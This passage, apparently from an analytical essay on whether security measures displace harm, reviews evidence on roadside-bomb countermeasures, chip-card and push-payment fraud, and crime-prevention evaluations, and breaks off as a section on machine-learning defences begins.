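The first two rows do not match, probably because they cover different periods and count attacks differently. Metz was also asking Congress to preserve his agency. But both rows indicate a large improvement. By Shell's figures, casualties per attack in Iraq were 75% lower at the end than at the start.

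The bombs were still cheap. Shell mentions a $265 bomb that could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle. At that price, the cost of the bombs needed to cause one casualty would have risen from $1,325 to $5,300, which an insurgent group could still afford. If armour and jammers could not make the bombs too expensive to use, the number of attacks had to fall for some other reason.

Insurgent bombing in Iraq began to fall sharply in June 2007. American reinforcements had been arriving for six months, and Sunni tribes were starting to side with the United States against the insurgents, a change known as the Awakening. Shell thinks this political shift reversed the trend. CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* (2010) puts the number of American soldiers wounded by bombs at about 336 a month in 2004–2008 and 25 a month in the first nine months of 2010, although American combat troops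 had left by the end of that period. House investigators concluded in 2008 that nobody could show which programmes run by JIEDDO, the Pentagon's counter-bomb agency, worked, or how well.

### What slowed the attackers

Losing members hurts a group most when they carry its knowledge in their heads. RAND's 2005 study notes that early in its campaign the IRA lost more members to its own bombs than to the British Army. Some of them therefore died before they could pass on what they had learned by experience. The Tamil Tigers trained combat divers but seldom used them for suicide attacks, because each attack would have killed a specialist. From early 2007 JIEDDO exploited this weakness more deliberately by targeting the people who financed, built and planted bombs. Over 18 months it supported missions that killed or captured 691 people whom it considered high-value targets. The effect of those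 losses is hard to separate from the effects of the reinforcements and the Awakening, which came in the same months.

Secrecy also slows learning. When more members hear about a failed attack, it is more likely that one of them will understand what went wrong, and less likely that a single arrest will erase the lesson. But the police can intercept messages, and any member who hears the lesson may be an informer. Infiltration was the security forces' main source of information about the IRA. Both the IRA and the Lebanese group Hizballah reorganised themselves to guard against it. Dividing a group into cells protects it from informers, but it can also prevent cells from learning from each other's mistakes.

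Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when nobody is eavesdropping. The political scientist Michael Kenney distinguishes technical knowledge (*techne*), which people can write down as a series of steps, from the practical know-how that comes with experience (*mētis*). *Beyond the Internet* (Kenney 2010) disputes the common view that terrorists can get what they need online without training camps or practice. Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, which draws on interviews with militants and police officers, adds that educated people do not necessarily make good terrorists, because they can follow instructions but lack practical experience.

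After the IRA's 1997 ceasefire, dissidents formed groups such as the Real IRA, which included former IRA members and could draw on their knowledge. But these groups lacked the whole organisation, with its engineers and years of practice. Police experts told RAND that some of them were returning to simpler methods because they could not make the more advanced ones work.

None of this helps much against a simple counter. Choosing an attacker who does not fit a profile takes little skill, and one group can explain the idea to another in a sentence. At least against human attackers, then, a defence is likely to fail sooner if they can beat it by behaving differently than if they need new equipment and experience in using it.

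### Whether the defenders' changes paid off

RAND uses the term "window of effectiveness" for the time a defence works before attackers find a way to counter it. A static defence has only one such window, so RAND's study recommends varied measures that defenders can adjust or replace as attackers expose the measures' weak points.

Protection then depends on how often defenders introduce a new measure. Suppose each measure takes 12 months to develop and works for six months before attackers counter it. Defenders who start each project only after finishing the last have a working measure half the time. If they run two projects at once, started six months apart, they always have one. JIEDDO had 301 projects under way in September 2008, though there was no guarantee that each would work for even six months.

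Contrary to another assumption in the example, a measure usually keeps some value after attackers have a counter. If the British Army had switched off its jammers, the IRA could have gone back to its old radio-controlled bombs. Defenders therefore have to keep funding old measures as well as new ones, and attackers have to work around all of them.

The best evidence on whether such adaptation works comes from Afghanistan. Trebbi and colleagues used declassified military records of 94,679 roadside-bomb events between 2006 and 2014, including explosions, bombs that troops cleared and stores of bomb materials that troops found. About 39% of the events were explosions, and that share did not fall over the eight years. Explosions also did not become less likely to kill or injure coalition soldiers, despite better armour and detectors.

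The military analyst Anthony Cordesman was more positive in July 2010, saying that successful attacks had risen far more slowly than attacks overall (*Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan*, 2010). Trebbi and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they cover four more years and take account of who was attacked and where.

A flat casualty rate could mean that the equipment was useless, or that it was just good enough to cancel out the insurgents' improvements. The Afghan police, who seldom updated their equipment, offer a rough comparison, and their casualty rate per explosion rose. Trebbi and colleagues calculate that if the coalition's rate had risen as fast, another 849 attacks would have caused casualties. Valuing each soldier's life at $10 million and assuming one to 1.5 casualties per attack, they put the benefit at 10 to 15% of the roughly $80 billion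 spent, though they call these figures conjectures.

The return may have been higher. The $80 billion appears to include vehicles bought for Iraq, while the 849 attacks were all in Afghanistan. The calculation also leaves out what troops gained by being able to travel at all. But the comparison assumes that the bombs would have improved just as much if the coalition had never changed its defences. Insurgents improved them partly to beat those defences, and RAND warns that a group that adapts successfully can become more dangerous than before. The police, who mostly drove ordinary pickup trucks, then faced bombs developed for armoured vehicles, so some of the measures that protected the coalition may have put the police in more danger.

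## Payment card fraud after the move to chip cards

Researchers can measure displacement more closely in card fraud than in hijackings or roadside bombs, because banks record both what thieves take by each method and how much honest customers spend in shops and online. The spending figures help researchers distinguish a change in thieves' behaviour from a change in shopping habits.

### How a chip prevents copying

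A magnetic stripe stores the card's number, its expiry date and some security digits, and every machine that reads the stripe gets the same data. Thieves attach small readers to cash machines and fuel pumps, a practice known as skimming, and write the data onto blank cards. A shop's terminal cannot distinguish these copies from the original. If the thieves also need the PIN, they hide a camera above the keypad.

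Chip cards follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. The chip holds a secret key that never leaves the card. For each payment, the chip uses the key to compute a new code, which the issuer (the customer's bank) checks before approving the payment. A thief who records the exchange cannot reuse the code, and cannot compute the next one without the key.

The chip plays no part in an online purchase. The customer types in the card's number, expiry date and three-digit security code, which are the same for every purchase, so anyone who steals them can use them. This is called card-not-present fraud, while card-present fraud is the use of a stolen or copied card at a terminal. A chip does not stop a thief from using a stolen card, so many countries introduced PINs along with chips.

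### The American liability shift

Chips protect customers only where merchants have terminals that read them. In some countries, governments pushed merchants and banks to adopt chips. In the United States, the card networks did so by changing who paid for fraud. Card issuers had generally paid for fraud on in-person purchases. From 1 October 2015, the merchant paid for counterfeit fraud if the customer's card had a chip and the merchant's terminal could not read it. The issuer still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020 before the change applied to them.

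Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) measured how the liability shift affected merchants in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. When a merchant is liable for a fraudulent payment, the card issuer takes the money back from the merchant's account through a chargeback. On in-person payments without a PIN, merchants' loss rate was six times as high in the first year after the shift as it had been two years earlier. They lost more than 9 cents per $100 of sales on stripe payments and 0.02 cents on chip payments. This gap exists mostly because the new rules make issuers pay for most fraud on chip payments, but it still gave merchants a strong reason to buy chip terminals. Some had already bought them and still had to pay for fraud while they waited for certification.

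Chargebacks also rose at petrol stations, where liability had not yet shifted. Hayashi and colleagues think thieves were using copied magnetic stripes while they still could. By 2022, chips handled nearly 90% of in-person payments on ordinary American debit and credit cards, up from less than 5% in 2015, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

### Britain, France and Australia

Other countries had moved to chip cards years before the United States. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019), written for the Atlanta Fed, examines three of them to see what Americans might expect.

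Britain had almost completed the change to chip cards by 2006. Counterfeit fraud on British cards fell to £47.6 million by 2010 and £24.2 million by 2017. Most of what remained happened abroad, where thieves could still use a copied magnetic stripe. By 2025, counterfeit fraud was down to £4.7 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association. But card-not-present fraud had grown to £409.4 million by 2017, and total card fraud that year was 55% higher than in 2010.

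Britons were also spending far more by card, and fraud as a share of that spending fell slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points. Those totals alone therefore don't show that chips achieved nothing overall.

In France, where every bank was issuing chip cards by 1994, counterfeit cards accounted for only 1% of fraudulent domestic payments in 2017. The fraud rate was much higher for payments made without the card present, at 36.4 basis points in 2015, but it fell to 26.0 within two years as more merchants began to check the identity of online customers.

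Australia had the worst results of the three. Its banks began issuing chip cards in 2008, but cash machines did not all have to read chips until the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud rose after shops became liable, because thieves could still use copied cards at cash machines. It fell sharply only in 2017. By then card-not-present fraud had reached A$476 million, or 85% of the total. The overall fraud rate had almost doubled since 2010, from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points.

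The overall fraud rate can rise just because more spending moves online, so even a rising rate does not prove displacement. Suppose thieves take 5 basis points of in-person spending and 20 of online spending. If the online share of spending grows from 20% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 8 to 12.5 basis points, although neither kind of payment has become riskier. The card-not-present rate is a better guide. It rose significantly in many countries in the 2000s, immediately after chips arrived, according to another Kansas City Fed briefing. This rise is the best evidence that chips drove thieves online.

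### American debit cards since 2015

The most recent American figures cover debit cards through 2023 and come from *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026), which separates two kinds of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it, and they traditionally relied on signatures. Single-message networks, such as STAR and Pulse, grew out of cash-machine networks and usually use PINs. The table gives fraud in basis points of in-person spending, and its figures for the earlier years come from the Kansas City Fed's previous briefing.

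| Fraud on in-person debit payments | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, dual-message | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, single-message | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| All card-present, dual-message | 10.1 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| All card-present, single-message | 6.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The card-present rate in 2023 was 1.0 basis point in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Both figures include credit cards, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. On dual-message networks, counterfeiting was only slightly less common in 2023 than in 2015, when the rate was 9.0.

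American chip cards still had a magnetic stripe, which thieves could copy, or "skim", without defeating the chip's security. If the chip fails, a terminal may read the stripe instead, so thieves make counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. The Kansas City Fed thinks skimming may partly explain why counterfeiting increased again after 2017.

Criminals could use stolen cards more easily in the United States than in most countries. Dual-message networks did not require a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring a signature. The rate of fraud with lost or stolen cards on these networks tripled, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023.

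Merchants bore more than half of the dual-message card-present losses in 2021, at 7.9 basis points, compared with 4.3 for issuers and 2.5 for cardholders. By 2023 cardholders' losses had risen to about 3.3 basis points. American law limits cardholders' debit card losses to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days and $500 if they take longer, but the limit can disappear if they wait more than 60 days after receiving the statement. The cause of the increase is unknown, but cardholders may have become slower to report fraud, or issuers may have become stricter about refunds.

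### Why Visa's figures look so different

Visa (2019) reported a much greater improvement. Between the third quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2019, counterfeit losses fell by 87% at American merchants who had completed the change to chips and by 62% at all American merchants. The overall card-present fraud rate fell by 40%.

The 87% figure applies only to places where chip cards accounted for at least three-quarters of in-person spending. Thieves with copied cards had good reason to avoid those places, and some probably went to shops that still used the magnetic stripe. The 62% figure includes those shops, so it is a better measure of the effect of chips.

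Visa's result is still far from Hayashi's, partly because of timing. Counterfeiting on dual-message debit cards also fell at first, by 27% between 2015 and 2017, and the later increase may not have gone far by early 2019, when Visa's comparison ends. Visa also counted dollars lost, while Hayashi divided losses by spending, but this difference makes the conflict harder to explain. If spending was growing, the fraud rate in Visa's comparison would have fallen even more steeply than the dollar losses did.

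The most likely explanation is that Visa included credit cards and Hayashi did not. King quotes Federal Reserve estimates that the in-person fraud rate across all card types fell from 12.2 basis points in 2015 to 9.3 in 2016, a drop of about a quarter. The Federal Reserve had no commercial interest in promoting chip cards. It has not repeated those estimates, so it is unclear whether the fraud rate for credit cards stayed down while the rate for debit cards rose again.

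### Whether American fraud moved online

American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reported that the card-not-present share of debit fraud cases had risen from 44% to 70%, while the card-not-present share of debit payments had risen only from 21% to 25%. It concluded that chips had pushed fraud online, but the fraud share could also have risen because chips reduced other fraud. If 44 of every 100 fraud cases are card-not-present and chips cut the other 56 to 19, the 44 become 70% of the total with no increase in online fraud.

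The Federal Reserve's estimates for all cards are stronger evidence. As the in-person fraud rate fell in 2016, the rate on remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points. At the 2015 rates, Americans' spending in 2016 would have produced about $3.8 billion of in-person fraud and the same amount of remote fraud. The actual losses were about $2.9 billion in person and $4.6 billion remotely. If displacement caused the whole increase in the remote rate, it cancelled almost all the benefit of chips in the first year.

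Debit card data give reason to doubt that the move to chips increased the rate of card-not-present fraud. Card-not-present spending on dual-message debit cards grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so the dollars lost would have grown fivefold even if the fraud rate had never changed. The rate did rise, but by less than 2 basis points in the two years after the October 2015 liability shift, compared with 2.6 (from 14.3 to 16.9) in the two years before it. Whatever was raising the rate before the shift may have continued afterward.

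The Kansas City Fed suggests two reasons why American debit cards saw no surge in online fraud like those in other countries. First, issuers and merchants already had fairly good tools for detecting online fraud by 2015, whereas countries that adopted chips in the early 2000s did not. Second, thieves had little reason to move online, because they could still copy magnetic stripes and use stolen cards without a PIN. The debit figures therefore do not show that thieves stay put when a measure works, since chips never closed off card-present fraud on those cards.

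Card-not-present fraud rates were still rising in 2023, and on both kinds of network they were higher than Australia's 19.2 basis points and the EEA's 10.3. They rose most steeply on single-message networks, by more than 10 basis points in two years. That increase probably has little to do with chips, because those networks handle only 5% of card-not-present debit spending and many issuers had limited their use for such payments until federal rules changed in 2022.

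Merchants generally pay for this kind of fraud. On dual-message networks it cost them 13.4 basis points in 2021, while issuers lost about 4.

### Strong customer authentication

European law now requires a check similar to the chip's for many online payments. Under this rule, called strong customer authentication, customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. For a remote payment, the authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee, so a thief cannot reuse it. For card payments, the check is usually done through a protocol called 3D Secure, which merchants in the United States use less widely. When a US merchant does use it, liability for fraud generally passes to the card issuer.

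The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which uses data from across the European Economic Area (EEA), puts the 2024 fraud rate at 9.1 basis points for remote card payments and 0.7 for in-person ones. Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, where authentication might not be compulsory, the fraud rate was 17 times that of domestic payments.

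Payment firms decide which payments to exempt, so these comparisons are not a clean test. For bank transfers, there is instead more fraud on authenticated payments, probably because the exempt ones include safe payments such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. Still, the pattern for cards is consistent with thieves looking for payments that escape the check, which the EBA and ECB also suspect.

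Thieves in Britain also get past the check by tricking customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send. They then use the codes to make a purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. This takes more work for less money. UK Finance counted 1.44 million cases of card-not-present fraud in 2016 and 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so total losses hardly changed. Over the same years, the overall rate of card fraud fell from 8.4 to 5.7 basis points of spending, on a series that runs somewhat higher than the one King used.

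### Scams in which the customer makes the payment

In authorised push payment fraud, the customer sends the money himself. A caller may pretend to be from his bank and tell him to move his savings to a "safe" account, or he may buy a nonexistent investment through a website. Authentication cannot help much, because the person passing the check is the customer.

Fraud that manipulates the payer into making a transfer is growing quickly in the EEA. Total losses from payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the EBA (2025), but stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Fraudulent transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the 2024 total, up 24%, and the share that involved manipulating the payer grew from 65% to 74%. Losses from manipulation therefore rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while losses from all other transfer fraud fell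 slightly.

British losses rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £583.2 million in 2021. They were down to £459.7 million in 2023 but had risen to £576.4 million by 2025. In the first half of 2026 they were £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, while fraud that customers had not authorised fell by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

The types of scam have changed more than the totals. In 2020, more than half of British losses came from scams in which the fraudster diverted a payment meant for a real person or firm to his own account. In 2025, less than a quarter did. Banks now check whether the name on the account matches the one the customer entered, which can expose such a diversion. The check is little use when the customer intends to pay the fraudster, for example for a fake investment sold under the name on the fraudster's account.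 Losses from this second group of scams, which also includes romance fraud and goods that never arrive, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

This looks like displacement from one kind of scam to another, but the figures do not show whether the same criminals switched. Online advertising and social media would have made fake investments easier to sell even if banks had never introduced the name check. Some victims also take years to realise they were scammed, so part of the loss recorded in 2025 comes from older scams. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use AI to make impersonations more convincing and to automate attacks, but they do not estimate how much of the loss this explains.

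Customers have much less protection against fraud when they send the money themselves. In the EEA in 2024, they bore about 85% of fraud losses on transfers, compared with 38% on cards. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries treat any payment that passed strong authentication as authorised by the customer, so a check that protects banks and merchants from some frauds may leave victims of others without a refund.

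Britain has moved the cost of these scams back to the banks by requiring payment firms, since October 2024, to reimburse most victims. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. In 2025, victims got back 61% of their losses, up from 42% in 2020. The rule gives both firms a reason to stop fraudulent payments, much as the liability shift gave American merchants a reason to buy terminals.

An independent review for the Payment Systems Regulator found that the regulator's policies had reduced losses in their first year (Regulation Tomorrow, *payment fraud falls by 73m following psr reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The total losses reported by UK Finance still rose by 19% in 2025. Both can be right because the regulator's rules cover only payments of up to £85,000 between British accounts, mostly from individuals and very small businesses, while UK Finance also counts larger payments and money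 sent abroad.

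## What evaluations of crime prevention found about displacement

Hijackings, roadside bombs and card fraud are well documented partly because the attackers adapted so visibly, so attackers may adapt less often than these cases suggest. Criminologists have evaluated hundreds of more ordinary measures, such as better locks, street lighting and police patrols. In many of these evaluations, they checked whether crime rose nearby, and in most comparisons it did not. This is the main evidence against the claim that hardening targets only displaces harm.

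### Locks, cameras and other changes to a place

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes a place to make crime there harder, riskier or less rewarding. Examples include locks, alarms, cameras and closed-off streets, so this review comes closest to testing fixed protective measures. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 gave information about displacement or diffusion of benefits. They contained 574 observations, because one evaluation might cover several neighbouring areas or types of crime. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%.

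The 26% is the share of observations with evidence of possible displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A rise of five burglaries in a nearby area could count as much as a rise of 50, and either could have had another cause.

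The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also breaks the results down by the form of displacement. Its counts add up to 572.

| What might change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Evaluators looked for these other forms much less often, and perhaps mainly where they expected to find them, so the true rates may be lower. Still, the finding that displacement and diffusion are equally common depends on the large number of observations about place.

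Whether a measure reduced crime overall depends on how much crime moved compared with how much the measure prevented. Researchers can estimate this if they have crime counts from before and after for the treated area (*A*), a buffer zone around it (*B*) and a control area that the measure should not affect (*C*). Guerette and Bowers used a statistic called the weighted displacement quotient:

*Q* = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

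The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after, and dividing by the control area's count allows for the general trend in crime. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area and rise from 50 to 55 in the buffer zone, while the control area stays at 200. Then *Q* is 0.025 / −0.2 = −0.125, so displacement has cancelled an eighth of the gain. A *Q* of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the whole gain. If the measure worked, a positive *Q* means that crime fell in the buffer zone too.

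Only 13 of the 102 evaluations reported enough data for this calculation. Guerette and Bowers found that when crime did move into the buffer zone in those studies, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the treated area. The measures were therefore still worthwhile on average, counting only nearby crime of the same kind. The calculation would not count crimes by a burglar who took up shoplifting or drove to another town.

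### Police patrols and larger areas

Other reviews deal mainly with policing, which is less like a lock because officers can respond to what they see. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) covers 44 evaluations of patrols, crackdowns and similar efforts in areas smaller than a city. In 39% of them, the evaluators themselves reported some displacement to other places. Sixteen had the data needed for a pooled estimate.

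For each of those studies, Bowers and colleagues calculated a ratio comparing the change in crime with the change in the control area. A ratio above 1 means crime fell further than in the control area, and a ratio below 1 means the area did worse. In the burglary example, the ratio is 100/60 = 1.67 for the treated area and 50/55 = 0.91 for the buffer zone. Some studies reported several results, so the review pooled the most favourable and the least favourable results separately.

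| Studies pooled | Treated areas | Buffer zones |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable results (16 studies) | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Least favourable results (15 studies) | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| Randomised trials only (5 studies) | 1.34 | 1.15 |

The randomised trials are the most trustworthy because they assigned the extra policing to areas at random. Their ratios imply about 25% less crime than expected in the treated areas and 13% less in the buffer zones. The 1.04 in the second row is not statistically different from 1. Buffer zones showed no change on average where police mainly added officers, and a slight, uncertain improvement where projects analysed a local problem and designed a response to it.

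Offenders must travel further to escape a measure that covers a larger area, but displacement from such an area may also be harder to notice. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), by Telep and colleagues, found 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot and pooled 20 of them. Crime declined significantly in the treated areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

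The review by CREST, which covers studies published up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that had looked for it, or 55%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Guerette and Bowers's because CREST counted studies, while they counted observations. A study that saw displacement in one of five comparisons would count as a full case in CREST's tally but as one in five in theirs.

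CREST also found diffusion in 30 of 33 studies and concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement. That comparison is weak, because evaluators seem to write about diffusion mostly when they find it. Among the 44 policing studies, 43% reported diffusion, only 5% reported its absence and the rest were unclear.

A more recent overview, *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), examined 17 systematic reviews of measures aimed at particular places. It concluded that most of the measures worked, usually with modest to moderate effects, and did not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Policing generally had larger effects than situational prevention. The reviews share many of the same evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reviews would be.

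### Police crackdowns in Jersey City

Most evaluators check for displacement as an afterthought. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) summarises an experiment in Jersey City, New Jersey, that the researchers designed specifically to detect displacement. They published the full results in 2006 as *Does crime just move around the corner*.

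The researchers chose one small area known for prostitution and another known for drugs and violent crime. They drew two buffer zones around each, one right next to the target area and one slightly further out. The buffer zones needed enough crime for a fall to be visible, but not so much that displaced offences would go unnoticed. The researchers also ruled out sites with a physical barrier at the edge, which might have stopped offenders from moving. They dropped a planned third site, for burglary, because the police did not carry out the measures consistently there.

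In the prostitution area, two full-time officers patrolled and made arrests, and female officers posed as prostitutes in seven operations to arrest clients. The city cleaned up trouble spots and fenced off a wooded area. In the drug area, the police replaced the usual two officers with a nine-officer task force, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. The buffer zones got no extra policing, and officers who made an arrest there had to justify it.

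The researchers had 12 trained observers watch single street blocks for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times in all. They did not rely on police records because these can rise simply when more officers are around to record crimes. In the prostitution area, the observers saw about three incidents per visit before the crackdown and one in its first month. After adjustment for the citywide trend, prostitution that month was also down 63% in the nearer buffer zone and 55% in the farther one.

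Visible drug activity fell by 55% in the drug area in the first month. It also fell in the buffer zones, but there was too little drug activity there for the change to be statistically significant at the usual level. Disorder, which included loud disputes and public drinking, fell significantly in the drug area and both buffer zones.

Interviews helped to explain why offenders had not moved. The researchers spoke to 47 people arrested in the prostitution area and 51 in the drug area. Only three prostitutes and six of the drug-area arrestees said they had moved their activities elsewhere. Weisburd and colleagues give these as 9.7% and 11.8%, so the first must be out of 31 people, perhaps because some of the 47 were clients. More offenders stayed in the same area but changed how they worked. Some prostitutes arranged to meet clients in advance instead of waiting on the street, and several worked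 very late at night or very early in the morning.

The interviews may understate movement, because people who left the area as soon as the crackdown began were less likely to be arrested there and interviewed. The fall in the buffer zones may also reflect arrests rather than offenders' choices, since some of the people the police took off the streets had probably been offending in both places. Locks and fences do not remove offenders, so they might not produce the same fall. However, Guerette and Bowers found a similar balance of displacement and diffusion for situational measures, which mostly do not depend on arrests.

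### Engine immobilisers

Electronic car immobilisers provide a test of a fixed measure. An immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by joining wires together. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% by 1998 as manufacturers prepared for the rule.

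The immobilizer rule depended on when a car was built, not on how likely thieves were to take it. This let van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, compare theft rates for cars built before and after the change, using Dutch data on individual models from 1995 to 2008. A simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit, since every thief who switched from a new car to an old one would widen the gap between the two theft rates. Van Ours and Vollaard therefore estimated the extra thefts of unprotected cars and subtracted them from the benefit.

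*The engine immobiliser*, by Van Ours and Vollaard, estimated a net fall in car theft of 40%. The working paper had estimated about 50%. Preventing one theft took 34 cars with immobilisers, which cost €1,700 at €50 per device. Van Ours and Vollaard found substantial displacement to older cars during the first ten years, but no sign of a shift to motorcycles.

Thieves had little trouble telling which cars to avoid, because Dutch number plates reveal roughly when a car was made. But they lacked an equally good substitute. A professional who wanted a recent car to resell soon found that nearly all recent cars had immobilisers. A joyrider could still take an older car without one, and replacing almost every car on the road takes about 25 years. The unprotected cars were therefore worth much less to the professional than to the joyrider.

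The effect of car immobilisers depended heavily on how many cars had them. Russell Webster, who runs a website on drugs and crime, describes research by Morgan, Shaw, Feist and Byron that compared countries where immobilisers became standard at different rates. At first the devices had a limited effect because thieves turned to older cars. Theft fell steeply once most cars had them.

At first, thieves who wanted a car with an immobiliser usually had to steal the key from a showroom, a changing room or the owner's home, or haul the car away on a truck. About ten years after the device was introduced, they learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key, but by then the immobiliser had prevented a great many thefts.

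### Why many offenders did not move

Familiarity with a place is the best-supported reason why offenders often don't move elsewhere. They learn which homes are empty and which way to run while going about their daily lives, and most of this knowledge is useless in another district. In Jersey City, most offenders lived near where they worked. One prostitute said that she always chose an area she knew so that she could find someone if she needed help. The Dutch criminologist Wim Bernasco found in 2010 that offenders were more likely to commit crimes near both their current and former homes.

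Some offenders lack the skills the alternative requires. Anyone could learn to hot-wire an old car, but reprogramming a newer one takes preparation and technical knowledge, which van Ours and Vollaard consider a particular obstacle for occasional thieves. Switching to another kind of crime can be just as hard. One of the Jersey City prostitutes tried to sell drugs but used them herself and ended up in a dispute with her supplier.

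Many crimes also happen only because there is an easy opportunity. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took being stopped as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing makes the same point with a hypothetical casual shoplifter, who is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security.

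Unfamiliar territory can be frightening as well as inconvenient. Jersey City's drug dealers expected violence if they moved into someone else's market. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said. Offenders also did not know how far the crackdown extended or how long it would last. Some may have assumed that the next block was covered too, which would explain part of the fall in crime in the buffer zones.

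Finally, moving takes effort. After a crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes told the researcher Roger Matthews that they had stopped because the obvious alternative was too far away to be worthwhile. The immobiliser also made theft more work, since stealing a key or bringing a truck takes longer than hot-wiring a car.

These obstacles deter some offenders more than others. One-off obstacles, such as learning a new district, do less to stop frequent offenders, though a long journey has to be made every time. The Center expects career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs to switch more readily than opportunists. Researchers have seldom tested these predictions directly, because few studies have asked offenders what they did after a measure was introduced.

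### How much displacement the studies could miss

Offenders may move to places or crimes that an evaluation does not cover. The Center's examples are another police district that does not share its data, shoplifting (which shops seldom report) and internet fraud. One reply is that offenders who dislike leaving familiar areas should move mostly to the buffer zone, if they move at all. Evidence from the New Deal for Communities, a British programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, fits this view. Of 383 buffer zones, 23% showed diffusion, 2% showed displacement and the rest showed neither. Diffusion was also more common than displacement when researchers looked for shifts between types of offence in the same zones.

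That reply works best for crimes in which distance matters. It hardly applies to someone who can commit the next crime from home. Card fraud in several countries, for example, appears to have moved online after chip cards arrived.

Evaluations may also miss displacement that is small relative to the normal variation in crime. Suppose a measure prevents 40 burglaries in a year, and half of them move into a buffer zone that normally has 400. The zone's total rises by 20, which is about as much as it might vary by chance. In a zone that normally had 50 burglaries, the same increase would stand out. Another weakness is that 25 of the 44 policing studies had no control area.

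Pooling the studies reduces this problem. If hidden displacement were common, buffer zones should show slightly more crime than expected on average, but most of the pooled estimates show less. They don't rule out hidden displacement, however. In the least favourable set of results in Bowers and colleagues, the uncertainty range for buffer zones runs from about 12% less crime than expected to 5% more. Crime in the treated areas was 13% lower. If a buffer zone had two and a half times as much crime as the treated area, a 5% rise there would roughly cancel the gain. Because the 5% figure is the upper end of the range in the least favourable results, a rise that large is unlikely in the typical project, though it could occur in some.

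Follow-up periods tend to be short, which can make a measure look more effective than it is if offenders need time to beat it. In a 2004 study, Bowers and two colleagues examined one such case, in which residents had gated off the alleys behind their homes. After a delay, burglars began to enter more often from the front. Burglary in the area still fell substantially overall, so front entry replaced only some of the lost opportunities.

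These studies include few professional offenders, which is the hardest objection to answer. Most concern street crime, burglary and disorder, and interviews with arrested people leave out those who are good at avoiding arrest. The Dutch figures on immobilisers partly answer the objection, because they include thefts by professionals and still show a large net fall over more than a decade. There is less evidence on terrorism. CREST points out that researchers know much less about changes of target, method and personnel than about changes of place, and the first three matter most when attackers choose their targets carefully.

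## Machine-learning defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Many of the burglars and car thieves in those evaluations gave up because carrying on meant working in unfamiliar streets, learning new skills or taking more risk. Researchers who attack machine-learning systems face none of these obstacles. They can run a copy of the defence on their own computers, see how it responds and try again as often as they like. Most of the defences they have chosen to attack this way have failed.

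### How small changes fool an image classifier

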